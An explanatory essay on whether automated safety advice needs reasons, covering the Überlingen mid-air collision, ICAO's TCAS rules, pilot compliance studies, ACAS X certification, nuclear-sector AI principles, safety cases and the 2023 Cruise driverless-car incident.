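Pilots must already obey some advice that comes without reasons, and that rule is now so clear largely because of the accident over Überlingen. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them children, and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was doing the work of two. Maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment and his main telephone lines, so colleagues in Germany who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

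The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. Seven seconds later, their TCAS told them to climb, while the Boeing's told its crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller couldn't see the TCAS advice, and he repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the two systems gave their advice.

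Unlike TCAS, the controller had given a reason, and it was true that there was crossing traffic. But he didn't know that the other crew were descending too. The two TCAS units had exchanged signals to send one aircraft up and the other down, so their advice used information that neither he nor the Tupolev's crew had.

The German investigators blamed the guidance on TCAS as well as the crew and the controller. They found that international rules, national rules and operators' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had told them to climb. About 100 people were hurt in the violent manoeuvre that avoided the collision.

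The International Civil Aviation Organization clarified its rules in 2003. Pilots must follow the advice immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre against it. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority. Once a crew reports the advice, the controller must stop giving instructions that affect their flight path until the encounter is over.

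Under this rule, a pilot must follow the advice even if she can't see why climbing is best, unless something she knows about her aircraft gives her a reason to refuse. This makes sense when two crews depend on each other, because neither could count on the other to do its part if each stopped to judge the advice for itself.

### Do pilots obey?

TCAS assumes that a pilot will begin to respond within five seconds and change vertical speed quite firmly. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared this assumption with radar recordings of aircraft around Boston whose crews had received advice to climb. Only 13 per cent of responses matched it. In another 63 per cent, the pilots moved the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they moved the opposite way.

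Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they could avoid it themselves. They are often right, but a pilot can be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge which one will end up higher. The figures are nearly twenty years old and come from one area, so pilots may well comply better now. Even so, a rule and a good safety record don't seem to be enough to make people follow advice that looks wrong to them.

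One remedy is to have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre that TCAS advises, so that it doesn't depend on the pilot's reaction. Airbus has offered this mode since 2009, and the crew can still take over. The designers of ACAS X instead adjusted the penalties that determine its advice, so that less of the advice would look wrong to pilots.

### How ACAS X got its approval

In 2018, RTCA and EUROCAE published a joint standard, DO-385 and ED-256, for the version of ACAS X meant for large aircraft. The FAA then used that standard as the basis for a technical standard order, which sets the minimum that equipment must meet.

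The standard supplies the official table, so manufacturers don't calculate their own. It also describes the surrounding algorithms in Julia, a programming language, so that engineers can run the description as well as read it. A manufacturer writes its own software, traces it to that description and checks that the software gives the same advice in a large set of test encounters. It can also confirm that every entry in its copy of the table matches the original.

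The tracing therefore works normally until it reaches the table. Each entry is required to match the official value, which came from the designers' calculation. To show that the values were good, the developers relied on evidence about the table as a whole, including the simulations and replays they had used to tune it, flight trials, some formal analysis, and reviews by pilots and controllers of whether the advice was acceptable.

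A neural network that copied this table would be harder to get approved in Europe. Authorities have generally treated misleading advice from a collision-avoidance system as hazardous, which puts the software at Level B, above the limit EASA has set for learned components. The limit does not apply to the table because it was not trained on examples, but that difference has little to do with whether a pilot or an engineer can say why climbing was best.

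### Nuclear power and automated driving

Nuclear regulators haven't required reasons for individual outputs either. In September 2024 the regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators ask developers to consider both how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without a person, and to build on existing safety engineering. Under these principles, an opaque model that suggests when to inspect a pump might be acceptable if engineers review its suggestions. A system that shuts down a reactor needs much stronger safeguards. At Sizewell B in England, the computerised shutdown system has a backup that uses no software, so safety doesn't depend entirely on anyone understanding the program.

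The regulators also discuss safety cases, which are common in British industry. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that makes driverless cars might claim that its cars will avoid pedestrians who step into the road. It could divide this claim into smaller ones about detecting people, predicting their movements and braking in time, and support each with test results. An assessor can then challenge a weak step, such as a detection test that included no one in a wheelchair.

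UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for makers of automated vehicles to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. It sets no pass mark for driving and doesn't require a neural network that people can interpret. The maker has to give reasons for believing that the car is safe, but doesn't have to explain each turn or stop.

After a crash, people do want reasons for a single decision. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers found that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was designed to pull the car over after one. Cruise changed the software in all 950 of its cars.

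The engineers could find that reason because the car had recorded its data and the software had a separate step for classifying collisions. If the fault had been spread through the weights of a network that steered the car directly, they might have learned only which situations it handled badly.
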